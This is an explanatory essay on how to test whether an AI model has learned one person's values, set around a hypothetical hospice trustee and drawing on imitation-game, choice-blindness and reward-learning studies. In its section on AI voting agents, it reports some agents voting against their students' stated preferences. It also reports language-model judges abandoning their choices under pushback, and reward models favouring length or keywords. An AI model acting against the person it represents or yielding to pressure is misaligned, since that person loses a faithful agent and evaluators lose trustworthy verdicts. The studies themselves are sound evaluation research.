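The fine-tuned model scored well above the retrieval model on BLEU-1, 0.158 to 0.101. An evaluator who relied on BLEU-1 would choose the fine-tuned model even for questions about the volunteer's opinions, where retrieval was more useful. The retrieval model scored higher on recall, perhaps because its replies were longer and so more likely to include the right words.

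Overall, the acquaintances ranked the models in much the same order as BLEU-1 did. They preferred the fine-tuned model's reply to the retrieval model's 61% of the time, which suggests that style had a large influence on them too. One prompt asked whether the volunteer preferred big or small cities, and the volunteer chose big ones. The fine-tuned model replied that both had their appeal. Its average rank was 3.33 (lower is better), compared with 3.50 for the retrieval model and 3.67 for the memory model, which both leaned towards big cities. The differences are tiny, but a model that got the preference right should have clearly beaten one that expressed no preference.

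Shi and colleagues tried to test style and personal knowledge separately. Half of their conversation topics were general, like the pineapple question, and half were personal, like a favourite holiday. Judges rated each partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). The table shows some of the models.

| Partner | Judged human | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
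| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 500 training examples, with memory | 25% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full training data, no memory | 42% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full training data, with memory | 44% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 71% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

A small fine-tuned model easily beat much stronger models that had only a prompt. The comparison slightly favors fine-tuning, because the prompt contained just one sample conversation of 15 to 38 messages, while the full training data averaged 13,000 examples per person. Adding memory raised the ratings on personal topics and lowered them on general ones, where the model sometimes forced remembered details into the conversation. This matches the pattern Guo and colleagues found, but each version had only about 100 conversations,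 so both changes could be noise.

As the last row shows, judges took the real person for an AI 29% of the time, so a perfect imitation would have scored about 71% rather than 100%. The best model's 44% is therefore closer to success than it looks.

None of the three studies tested a model near the current frontier. Newer models probably imitate people better, so it is more important to know what passing the test would mean.

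### A friend as the impostor

The Personal Imitation Game also measures how well judges do when the impostor is human. Ten groups of three people who knew one another played three rounds each, taking turns as the judge, the target and the impostor. If the judge was right, the judge and the target shared $10. Otherwise, the impostor got it.

The judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 73%. The interval includes 50%, so the result doesn't show that they did better than chance. Their average confidence was 86% when they were right and 72% when they were wrong.

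This is a serious problem for using the game as a test of values. The human impostors presumably had their own priorities, and they still passed as their friends in 13 rounds. If a judge can spend ten minutes planning an elephant rescue with someone and not notice that it's a different person, the judge is unlikely to notice that a model has the wrong priorities.

The researchers then built a model of one of their own team, using a decade of his messages and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired. The judges were 20 of his friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years and weren't told that an AI was playing. In ten rounds the model competed against a human friend who was also imitating him, and the judges picked the model as the real person in seven. In another twenty rounds the model competed against the man himself, and the judges correctly picked him in thirteen.

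Neither result differs significantly from chance (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26). The judges would have needed to choose the model in at least 9 of the 10 rounds, or the real man in at least 15 of the 20, to reach the usual 5% level. The second comparison also had flaws that could have helped either side. The judges had already seen the model's messages in an earlier round, and the researcher had to answer two chats at once.

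A result like thirteen out of twenty doesn't show that the model passed, even though the judges didn't do significantly better than chance. The 95% interval for the twenty rounds runs from 43% to 82%, so friends might be unable to recognise this man at all, or might recognise him four times out of five. Treating every non-significant result as a pass would also make smaller studies easier to pass. It is better to set a limit in advance, for example that judges must be right less than 60% of the time, and require the whole interval to fall below it. This would take about 100 rounds even if judges were right exactly half the time.

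### What the judges go by

After the human-only games, the researchers interviewed the players and sorted the clues they mentioned into twelve types. Most groups relied on four: word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, signs of conscientiousness, and signs of extraversion. They rarely mentioned values and preferences. The players may have left out clues that influenced them without their noticing, but the topics offered few others.

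Judges also relied most often on style, both when the model fooled them and when they detected it. Five of the seven who chose it over the real man said they had relied on writing style, while others noticed that it used his favourite emojis and phrases too often. A few comments were closer to character than to style. One friend grew suspicious when the model ignored an insult, because the real man "would've pushed back", and another said he would have been more proactive. The model's prompt may partly explain this behaviour, since it told the model to stay on topic.

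Style can mislead judges even about whether a writer is human. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish in which sixteen judges cited informal language as a reason for their decision. They always took it as a sign of a human, but in most of those cases the AI had written the informal reply.

Judges can also overlook what a reply says. One of the IMPersona chats was about a class the person had often skipped but still passed. The model wrote that the number of classes it had skipped was "insane", and then that it hadn't skipped any. The judge gave the model 7 out of 7 for humanness and praised its authentic attitude to humanities classes.

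Judges may also catch a model for reasons unrelated to the person. According to Shi and colleagues, questions about current events or the partner's surroundings reliably exposed the model. If Ana's twin fails because it doesn't know whether it is raining at the hospice, that isn't evidence of whether it would vote for the nurse.

### How well friends know a person's priorities

Even if judges ignored style completely, their accuracy would be limited by how well they knew the person. That limit may be quite low, and some of the best evidence concerns decisions that matter in hospice care.

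Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland how important various things, such as avoiding overtreatment or not dying alone, would be to their partner in the last six months of life. On average, they chose exactly the same answer as their partner on 5.1 of 11 questions, and correctly judged whether their partner considered something important or unimportant on 8.6. But large majorities rated many of these things important, so someone who guessed the typical answer would also have done well. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

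Researchers found something similar in earlier studies that asked relatives and other stand-ins to predict a patient's treatment choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and stand-ins. The stand-ins were wrong about 32% of the time, and Meier and colleagues note that they often projected their own preferences onto the patient. A trustee who loves galas might likewise assume that the reply in favour of a gala is Ana's. Language-model judges make a similar mistake when they favour answers they agree with.

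Friends know something about a person's values. In *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues compared people's descriptions of their own values with descriptions by others. For four broad groups of values, the median correlation was 0.47, almost as high as the 0.51 for personality traits. But a correlation of 0.47 means the two descriptions share only about 22% of their variation.

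An evaluator can first check how well the judges know Ana. Each trustee predicts her answers to twenty difficult questions, without discussing them with her, and the evaluator compares the predictions with her answers. If the treasurer gets 14 right, but assuming that Ana agrees with the board's majority would have got 13 right, the treasurer has shown little knowledge of Ana in particular. If such a judge can't tell the model from Ana, it is probably because the judge doesn't know her priorities well enough.

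### Bringing the test closer to values

A defender of these tests could reply that the right judges and questions fix much of this. Guo and colleagues chose opinion prompts to elicit judgments that should stay stable over time, and retrieval helped on those prompts, which suggests that the judges responded to content as well as tone. The acquaintances also rejected imitations that strangers preferred to the real person, so they must have used some knowledge of the volunteer.

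This reply is partly right. A test with opinion prompts and old friends is better evidence about values than one with small talk and strangers. But the extra things the friends knew might have been mostly about how the volunteer writes, and Guo and colleagues didn't remove style from the replies to check. Answering their opinion prompts also required no sacrifice, as with most survey questions.

The topics in the Personal Imitation Game have the same weakness. In one, there is a bomb among priceless artefacts in a busy museum, which comes close to a real conflict. But the players have to find a plan that harms neither the people nor the artefacts, so they don't have to choose between them.

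The evaluator could instead tell Ana and the model that the hospice can't afford both its day centre and overnight stays for relatives, and ask which it should cut. Someone rewrites both answers in the same plain style, and the trustees say which is Ana's. If they choose correctly and can explain why, they have probably found a fault in the model. If they can't choose, the model may have matched Ana, or the trustees may not know what she would do.

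Once Ana has answered the question herself, however, the evaluator can compare her decision with the model's without the trustees' help. The trustees are more useful for noticing faults that nobody thought to test for. They might see that the model reached Ana's decision for a reason she would find offensive, or that it decided to close the day centre without mentioning the volunteers who run it, whom Ana would have phoned first.

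## Asking the person whether the model is right

The evaluator can ask Ana herself, who knows things her fellow trustees can only guess at, such as options she rejected without telling anyone and reasons she kept to herself. If values are what a person endorses on reflection, her considered judgment also helps determine what her values are. And because the model will act in her name, she is entitled to reject it even if the treasurer predicts her votes better than she does.

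This authority doesn't make her an accurate judge. She may recognise herself in a description that fits every hospice trustee, approve a draft she has barely read, or adopt an opinion because the model's output made a persuasive case for it. Before treating her approval as evidence, the evaluator needs to know how often she would approve something wrong.

### Four ways of asking

| What Ana does | What it can show | How it can mislead | Control |
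|---|---|---|---|
| Rates a profile of her values | Whether she recognises herself in it | Vague or flattering statements suit almost anyone | Have her rate someone else's profile too |
| Chooses blind between her profile and another person's | Whether the profile is specific to her | Biographical details give the answer away | Remove names, jobs and events |
| Corrects the model's drafts | Where the model goes wrong | A one-word correction may reverse the decision | Count changed decisions separately |
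| Approves or overrules decisions over weeks | Whether the model copes with real business | She stops reading carefully | Plant some wrong decisions |

Ratings are the easiest evidence to collect, but they measure the person's impression of the model. *AI and My Values* had participants chat with a bot for weeks and then spend two hours examining its portrait of their values. The study's stated aim was to learn how people experienced the portrait, rather than how accurate it was.

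### When the judges are not the users

Many researchers who want human judgments hire people to stand in for the user. Zhang and colleagues did this in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, which aimed to replace synthetic data with real conversations and human judgments. They took 550 chatbot conversations by 50 users from existing datasets, divided personalisation into three stages, and had three hired annotators judge the models' work at each stage.

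| Stage | Human judgments | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts about the user | 5,949 | Annotators found problems with an additional 22% of facts when the conversations were real rather than synthetic |
| Choosing facts relevant to a new request | 11,919 | Models marked 40–60% as relevant, annotators about 20% |
| Writing a personalised answer | 1,101 | 54.6% of personalised answers were no better than generic ones |

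A language model sorted the 1,225 doubtful facts by type of error. More than half were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone was learning French. Another 16% came from confusing the task with the person, as when a model read a fictional cover letter and concluded that the user had worked in marketing for five years. Similarly, a model that had helped Ana draft a speech for the treasurer's gala could conclude that she likes galas.

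At the second stage, one small model classified a user's creativity as relevant to a factual question about how a mode differs from a scale in music. At the third, annotators rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the generic answer) to 5 (strongly for the personalised one). Their average was 3.18, barely above neutral, while the averages of five language-model judges ranged from 3.41 to 4.02.

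The annotators had never met the users, so they could tell whether a conversation supported a fact but not whether the fact was true. Someone who asked for one French translation may be learning French, even if nothing else in the conversation suggests it. The annotators also often disagreed, with a kappa of about 0.31 on the extracted facts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally judge a personalised answer. For example, real users interviewed about the deep research tool found errors that its offline metrics had missed.

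Outsiders can still save Ana some work. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' verdicts, used it to flag unsupported facts, and had the original model revise them. In a test on 250 facts, the share the annotators accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. An evaluator could filter Ana's profile this way before showing it to her.

### Descriptions that fit everyone

Suppose the profile reads, "You care deeply about people, but you are realistic about money and impatient with empty gestures." Ana gives it 5 out of 5, and the treasurer would probably do the same.

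In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave his psychology students what they took to be individual personality profiles. They had all received the same text, most of it from a newsstand astrology book. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly) reports that the students rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and nobody rated it below 2. This tendency to accept vague, general descriptions as personally accurate is called the Barnum effect. Forer compares such descriptions to the observation that an animal has two eyes, which is true of all vertebrates and so can't be used to tell one from another.

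People are just as ready to believe a computer. Participants in *Super-intelligence or Superstition* (2024) generally found made-up predictions about their behaviour convincing when they thought an AI had produced them. On a seven-point scale of validity, they rated these predictions 0.66 points higher than ones attributed to astrology, and not significantly differently from ones attributed to a personality test.

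To control for the Barnum effect, the evaluator has the same model write a decoy, a profile of somebody else in the same format. Ana rates both without knowing which is hers. If she gives her own profile 4.5 and the decoy 4.2, only the 0.3 difference suggests that the profile describes her specifically. Ana would easily reject a decoy about a nightclub promoter, but that would show only that the model knows she is a hospice trustee. A decoy about another retired nurse on a hospice board also controls for stereotypes about people like her.

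One choice between two profiles is weak evidence, because Ana would be right half the time by guessing. The evaluator can split the profiles into ten pairs of statements and have her pick the statement about her in each pair. If she guessed, she would get eight or more right 5.5% of the time, and nine or more 1.1% of the time. The statements should describe trade-offs the two people might make differently, such as "would turn down free television coverage if filming took nurses off the ward".

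The test needs a separate control for flattery. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people rated favourable predictions about themselves as more valid, personalised, reliable and useful than unfavourable ones, whether they were told the source was an AI, astrology or a personality test. A decoy should therefore be as complimentary as the real profile. The evaluator can also write a flattering and a less flattering version of each statement. "You stand up for patients whatever the cost" and "You'd let the charity run short of money sooner than cut patient care" describe much the same priority. If Ana accepts the first and rejects the second, she may be responding to the compliment.

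### Failing to notice a swapped choice

In a choice-blindness experiment, the researcher secretly replaces what someone chose with what they rejected, then asks them to explain the choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this on 50 online workers who read pairs of answers and selected the better one in each, a standard task in training chatbots. Each worker judged 20 pairs. After four of the 20 choices, the next page showed the rejected answer under a heading that labeled it as the worker's selection.

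The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). In 21% of cases, the worker's explanation drew on the content of the answer they had rejected. One worker had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, for "specific and accurate information". Another 34.5% of the explanations matched the answer the worker had originally chosen, so the workers had kept some memory of their choices. Most of the rest were too vague to trace to either answer.

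Detection rates have varied widely. In the first such experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces. They missed 87% of the swaps at the time and still hadn't detected 70% after the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements on a questionnaire, then used a hidden paper slip to reverse the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden from mass surveillance of email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. People corrected 41% of the reversals on the spot, far more than in the face experiment. Even so, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of at least one of their original positions.

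*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) argues that many people notice the swap and don't mention it. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs and reported 56% of the swaps immediately. After the researchers explained the trick, the participants correctly picked out most of the others, which brought the total to 92%. Their pupils had also widened during swaps they didn't report at the time, which suggests surprise. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

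| What people were choosing or rating | Swaps reported at once | Reported at once or later |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, first experiment | 13% | 30% |
| Moral statements | 41% | 47% |
| Photographs, Grassi and colleagues | 56% | 92% |
| Faces, Grassi and colleagues | 60% | 72% |
| Chatbot answers | 9% | Not reported per swap |

If Ana approves a wrong decision, it goes out in her name whether she missed the error or kept quiet about it, but the two problems have different remedies. To discourage silence, the evaluator can tell her that the model makes mistakes and give her a button marked "I wouldn't decide this". The warning may not help her notice more errors, though. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people who were warned detected swaps sooner but didn't detect more of them.

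### Are deep commitments safer?

Ana will probably do better than Wu's workers. The workers had no stake in the answers, which were often about equally good, and their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The page that asked them for an explanation showed only one answer, so they couldn't compare it with the other. Ana, a trustee who has argued for a night nurse all spring, is much more likely to notice if a letter in her name supports the gala.

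The older experiments partly support this. Hall and colleagues found that the more strongly people agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to correct its reversal. Politically active participants did better on current issues than on abstract principles. In both experiments by Grassi and colleagues, people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice.

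However, people can miss a reversal even when they feel strongly about the issue. People in the moral survey missed 31% of reversals when their original rating was at the very end of the scale. Those who said their moral opinions were generally strong did no better than others. The title of *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* indicates that making the choice more relevant to the self didn't help younger participants either.

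Ana would therefore probably catch a reversed vote on an issue she has fought over. She is less likely to notice two priorities in the wrong order in a long profile, or a letter that gets her decision right but gives a reason she doesn't hold. The evaluator shouldn't apply the 91% figure to her, but can measure her own rate by planting errors of each kind and counting how many she catches.

### Language-model judges under the same test

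Replacing Ana with a language-model judge might not give steadier verdicts. Wu had fifteen models choose between two answers and give a reason, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the answer it rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

The models could usually check the claim against their own earlier explanation, which was still in the conversation. When Wu limited their first answer to a letter, with no explanation, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly all the false claims, perhaps because they compared the two answers again.

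Disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly described the model's choice but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The thirteen models with a clean version of this test gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. These models are no longer current, so an evaluator should repeat the test on the judge they plan to use. It is also safer to score each reply in a new conversation, without revealing which answer the evaluator prefers.

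### Opinions that form during the questioning

If people often construct their preferences as they answer, as Slovic argues, then asking Ana about the model could change what she thinks. Choice blindness experiments, which secretly swap a person's choice for another option, provide some evidence of this. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people have shown an increased preference for the swapped-in option immediately afterwards. The evidence on political commitments is mixed. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, although an earlier Swedish study did find one. The Argentine participants were also less confident in the manipulated answers, even when they didn't detect the manipulation.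 So it is worth asking Ana how sure she is of each verdict and returning to the ones she is unsure about.

A model can change someone's opinion without tricking them. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), from the same research programme as *AI and My Values*, reports that five of twenty participants preferred the chatbot's chart of their values to the one based on their own survey answers. The chatbot based its chart on their conversations and gave its reasoning for every score.

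One participant realised that she had misread survey questions which the model had interpreted correctly, so her own answers were the inaccurate ones. Letting people see a model's reasoning can help them catch such mistakes. But someone might also prefer the chatbot's chart because it is more flattering or its explanations are persuasive. The researchers report that the AI reshaped how participants saw themselves.

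Asking again after a delay can help separate these effects. Suppose Ana writes down her answers to a long list of questions before using the model, and the model's answers differ from hers on 40 of them. The evaluator shows her the model's answers and reasons for 20 of the 40, chosen at random. A month later, someone else asks her all 40 again in different words.

| | Ana now agrees with the model | Ana keeps her first answer |
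|---|---|---|
| Saw the model's reasons | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Didn't see them | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The three changes in the second row come from the ordinary inconsistency that sets the retest ceiling and from any slips in her first answers. The model's influence probably caused the other five, although a gap this large in this direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The evaluator shouldn't count those five as cases where the model was already right about her.

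Ana's changes of mind could still be improvements. If she hears an equally good argument for her original answer and still prefers the model's answer, she may have worked out something about her values with the model's help. If she switches back, her opinion on that question depends on who spoke to her last.

### Following one person for months

Gwern goes furthest in making the person the judge. The essay on "guardian angels" argues that the only meaningful evaluation of a model meant to emulate one user is "longitudinal and n = 1", which means following that one user over time. No leaderboard can measure how well a model understands what a particular person wants, and optimising for public benchmarks pulls the model back towards what suits everyone. Impressive demonstrations don't help either, because an audience can't tell whether the model resembles its user.

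Gwern suggests three measures besides accuracy and the prediction of held-out text. The endorsement rate is how often the person accepts what the model produces. Edit distance is how much they change its drafts. Regret per query can be read as the average loss per request from the model doing something worse than the person would have wanted. Ana could score the harm of each mistake from 0 to 10, and the evaluator could divide the total by the number of requests. A total of 24 over 60 requests would give a regret of 0.4 per request.

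Regret is the most useful of these measures for judging values, because a mistake about nurses affects it much more than a mistake about biscuits. Edit distance is the least useful on its own because, like word overlap, it compares wording rather than decisions. Ana can correct Model A's "Ambassador. Obvious. Do it." by changing one word, but she would need 16 word edits to turn Model B's answer, which already had the right decision, into "Staff. Obvious. Do it."

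Endorsement rates depend on how carefully she reads. If q is the share of drafts with the right decision, a is how often she approves a right one and b is how often she approves a wrong one, then

endorsement rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Say Ana approves 94% of the drafts. To estimate b, the evaluator asks her in advance how she would decide some questions, later mixes in drafts that reverse those decisions, and makes sure none of them are sent. If she approves 98% of right drafts and 60% of wrong ones, then q is (0.94 − 0.60)/(0.98 − 0.60) = 0.89. If she missed wrong drafts as often as Wu's workers missed swaps, only 43% of the decisions would be right at the same 94% approval rate.

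Gwern also expects a good model to ask its user many questions at first and then fewer, until it asks only a few hard ones a day. It should never stop asking altogether. But a model could ask fewer questions because it has become overconfident, so the evaluator needs to have Ana review a random sample of the decisions the model made without asking her.

In Gwern's proposal, the answers to these questions become training data, so mistakes in them could do lasting harm. Wu tested this by swapping 30% of the labels used to train a small model that scores answers. When the swaps were on the pairs the model had separated most easily, the resulting model disagreed with one trained on the original labels in 23% of test cases, compared with 40% when the swaps were on the closest pairs. Hard questions are the most informative ones to ask Ana, but she is also most likely to answer them inconsistently,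 so they are worth asking twice.

### Why one person isn't enough

Gwern argues convincingly that the person being modeled should do the scoring. If Ana's priorities differ from other people's, averaging other people's verdicts can't show whether her model has learned hers. Long use also reveals problems that an hour's test would miss. For example, a model may handle routine letters well but fail when the hospice loses a grant.

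A single person's scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose Ana and the treasurer each use a personalised model for three months, and on random days the software secretly substitutes an unpersonalised one.

| | Approves personalised model | Approves unpersonalised model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
| Treasurer | 78% | 61% | 17 points |

Ana's model has the higher score, but the treasurer's shows much more evidence of learning. Ana may be lenient, or most sensible people might make the same decisions she does. The control is especially important for Gwern's ideal of output that makes the user think "that is what I would have said—but better", because Ana might endorse a draft for being better than hers in a way that any strong model could have managed.

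This comparison still involves only one person at a time, and it fits Gwern's proposal, which includes blind tests between versions of the user's model. Comparing methods requires more people. Gwern has over a million chat messages and about five million words each of essays and notes to train on, and a method that works for him might fail for a trustee with 200 short emails. To compare across people, a developer can average users' gains over their own baselines, with each person still judging their own model.

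A prospective user also needs other people's results. Without them, the user would have to let an untested model make decisions for months to find out whether it's right. Gwern's essay proposes a prototype and some tests, such as whether the prototype can turn a one-sentence topic into an essay Gwern would publish unchanged, but it doesn't report any results.

### Agents that vote for their users

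Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a classroom trial of models that make decisions on behalf of particular people. Thirty Stanford students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would later be used as a test. Each student then explained their views in class to an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The agents voted on the same ten proposals and matched their students 62% of the time on average.

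Random guessing would match 50% of the votes, but the write-up doesn't report a score for an agent that always votes with the class majority, so it is unclear how much of the 62% match came from knowing the individual. The students were also surveyed only once. Some changed or discovered their views while talking to their agents, and an agent that had learned a student's new view would be marked wrong where that view differed from the old vote.

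Two agents predicted all ten votes correctly. If every agent had a 62% chance of getting each vote right, the chance of two or more perfect scores among thirty agents would be only about 3%. So some agents probably knew their students better, or some students were easier to predict. One of the two students had asked her agent for questions it thought she would find hard, and the other had told his agent to challenge his answers. Both methods are promising, but the evidence for them is weak because it comes from two successes picked out afterwards.

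The following week, the agents debated three divisive proposals and could buy and sell votes with tokens. One agent voted against its student's preferences on all three proposals. Another changed its vote on the proposal its student cared about most, without clear justification. A third sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two. The student said this matched his preferences better than anything else in the run, though it may have been a fluke.

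According to Free Systems, almost none of the agents had been built to account for what their students would give up for something more important. Ten yes-or-no answers record preferences but not their order of importance, so even an agent with a perfect score on the first test could have bargained badly in the second.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes testing AI representatives in real shareholder votes, where users would have something at stake, unlike students with classroom tokens. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes another project, Habermolt, in which each agent interviews its user before deliberating for them. Users can keep checking their agent's statements and revise them as their own views change.

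Before testing an agent like this, the evaluator and Ana have to agree on what counts as a right vote. A delegate votes as the person would vote now, while a trustee votes for what it judges to be in the person's long-term interest. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) simulated both on US policy issues. When the models gave more weight to long-term interests, their votes were closer to expert consensus on well-understood questions, but closer to the model's default position on questions without clear agreement.

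Experts have no consensus on many of Ana's hardest decisions. If she asks for a delegate, the evaluator can compare its votes with answers she wrote down beforehand. But if she wants an agent that sometimes departs from her stated view, those answers can't show whether a departure was right. She would have to judge each departure herself, preferably after a delay and after hearing the other side. The evaluator should also give the same questions to an agent that has no information about her. If that agent departs from her answers on the same questions as her agent does, her agent is probably substituting the model's default opinions for her values.

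## Offering choices in which style and values point different ways

If the patient-care proposals Ana supported were always blunt and the publicity proposals she opposed were always glossy, a model that picks the blunt option will predict all her votes. She will also approve of its decisions as long as the nurses and the publicity firm keep writing the way they do. To find out what the model has learned, an evaluator has to offer it a choice in which the patient-care option is glossy and the publicity option is blunt.

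### Why more of the same evidence doesn't help

Researchers have studied this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what a person or animal wants from how it behaves. They represent its wants as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell point out that the same behaviour can be the best choice under many different reward functions. One of these gives everything the same number, as if Ana cared about nothing, which would make voting for the night nurse as good as any other choice.

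Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every number, or adding 10 to each, leaves all of Ana's decisions unchanged. The ambiguity matters when two reward functions fit everything she has done so far but would lead to different decisions in a new situation. An experimenter can remove it by creating that situation, because each decision rules out the reward functions that would have led to a different one. If the experimenter can set up any situation and the person always does what is best by her own standards, a small number of well-chosen situations is enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that sufficiently different situations also help when people's choices are partly random.

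Without new situations, even unlimited data may not be enough. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined. For example, suppose the hospice's galas have always had an even chance of success. On one account of Ana's values, a successful gala is worth 10 to her and a failed one −10. On another, the figures are 2 and −2. Both accounts make a gala worth 0 on average, so her votes on such galas fit both equally well. If a sponsor's help then raises the chance of success to 80%, the gala is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on the first account and 1.2 on the second. If the alternative is a hoist worth 3, Ana would vote for the gala on the first account and the hoist on the second.

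Skalse and colleagues prove that after a change like this, a reward function that fitted all the earlier behaviour can be wrong by any amount in the situations that changed. Most kinds of data leave similar gaps when they come from a single setting, so Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several. They also note that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decisions. For example, a model that follows blunt wording will work well for Ana until the head of nursing starts using a chatbot to polish her proposals.

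### What no choice can settle

Ana also makes mistakes, so new situations may not be enough to identify her values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person using a reward function and a "planner" that turns it into behaviour, including any errors and biases. They prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The table shows four accounts of Ana that predict exactly the same votes.

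| What Ana wants | How she turns it into votes |
|---|---|
| Good patient care | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
| Bad patient care | By doing the reverse of what would get it, with the same mistakes |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| To cast exactly the votes she casts | Perfectly |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest account, fails. The account in which Ana wants bad care is about as simple as the one in which she wants good care. The last two accounts are probably simpler than either, because they don't have to specify which of her votes were mistakes.

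Since all four accounts predict the same vote in every situation, the evaluator can't devise a choice that distinguishes them. The evaluator has to make assumptions that don't come from watching her, such as that she usually votes for what she thinks is better, and that a vote she regrets on reflection was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

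This difficulty is less serious for the question about wording. "Ana votes for patient care" and "Ana votes for the blunt proposal" predict different votes when the patient-care proposal is glossy and the other is blunt, so such a choice can distinguish between the two.

### How much a separating choice is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose each explanation of Ana's votes gives a probability of 0.9 to the option it predicts she will choose, to allow for slips.

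In twenty past votes, the patient-care proposal was also the blunt one. Whether Ana chose by values or by style, the probability that she would vote for it was 0.9, so each vote for it gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.9 = 1. A vote against it would give 0.1/0.1, which is also 1. The product of all twenty ratios is 1, so the record favours neither explanation, and more votes of the same kind wouldn't change that.

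Now the board considers a glossy proposal for a physiotherapist and a blunt one for a website. Ana votes for the physiotherapist. This vote has a probability of 0.9 if she votes based on patient care and 0.1 if she votes based on blunt wording, so it is nine times as likely under the first explanation. An evaluator who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now be 90% confident that she votes based on patient care. This vote provides more evidence than the previous twenty did.

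If Ana chooses patient care in two out of three such votes, the ratio is

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9

because the vote for the blunt option cancels one of the others. Three out of three would give 729.

The same arithmetic applies when the evaluator gives Ana's model the choices to find out which rule it follows. But the ratio of 9 assumes that a model with either rule follows it 90% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, one separating choice gives a ratio of 1.5, and the choices that fit patient care must outnumber those that fit the other rule by six for the ratio to pass 9.

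A model may also follow neither rule strictly. Suppose it chooses the patient-care option in 70% of separating choices, and the evaluator wants to show that this isn't just an even split. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of choices needed is about

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 47 choices, the model would have to pick patient care in at least 31 for the result to be significant. If its true rate were 60%, the evaluator would need about 194 choices. The choices also have to differ in substance, since 47 rewordings of the night-nurse question would mostly test one opinion.

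Few people's records contain that many choices that separate style from values. Developers have similar trouble with reward models, which they train on people's choices between answers and then use to score a chatbot's output. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites research showing that limited preference data can't separate the intended reward from incorrect alternatives, and that some reward models learn to favour length or particular keywords regardless of the answer's quality.

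### The Deep Value Benchmark

Researchers can find out which of two explanations a model tends to adopt by giving it examples that fit both, then a choice on which they disagree. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3 and simple features of text in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one test, the model saw 16 reviews, in which every positive review was about a film and labelled 1, and every negative review was about a restaurant and labelled 0. The model then had to label new reviews, such as a positive review of a restaurant. It usually labelled them by sentiment rather than subject, and it also relied on sentiment over length or final punctuation. So language models don't always pick the more superficial of two features. On some other tasks, though, the original GPT-3 relied on surface features such as shared words,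 while a version trained to follow instructions relied more on meaning.

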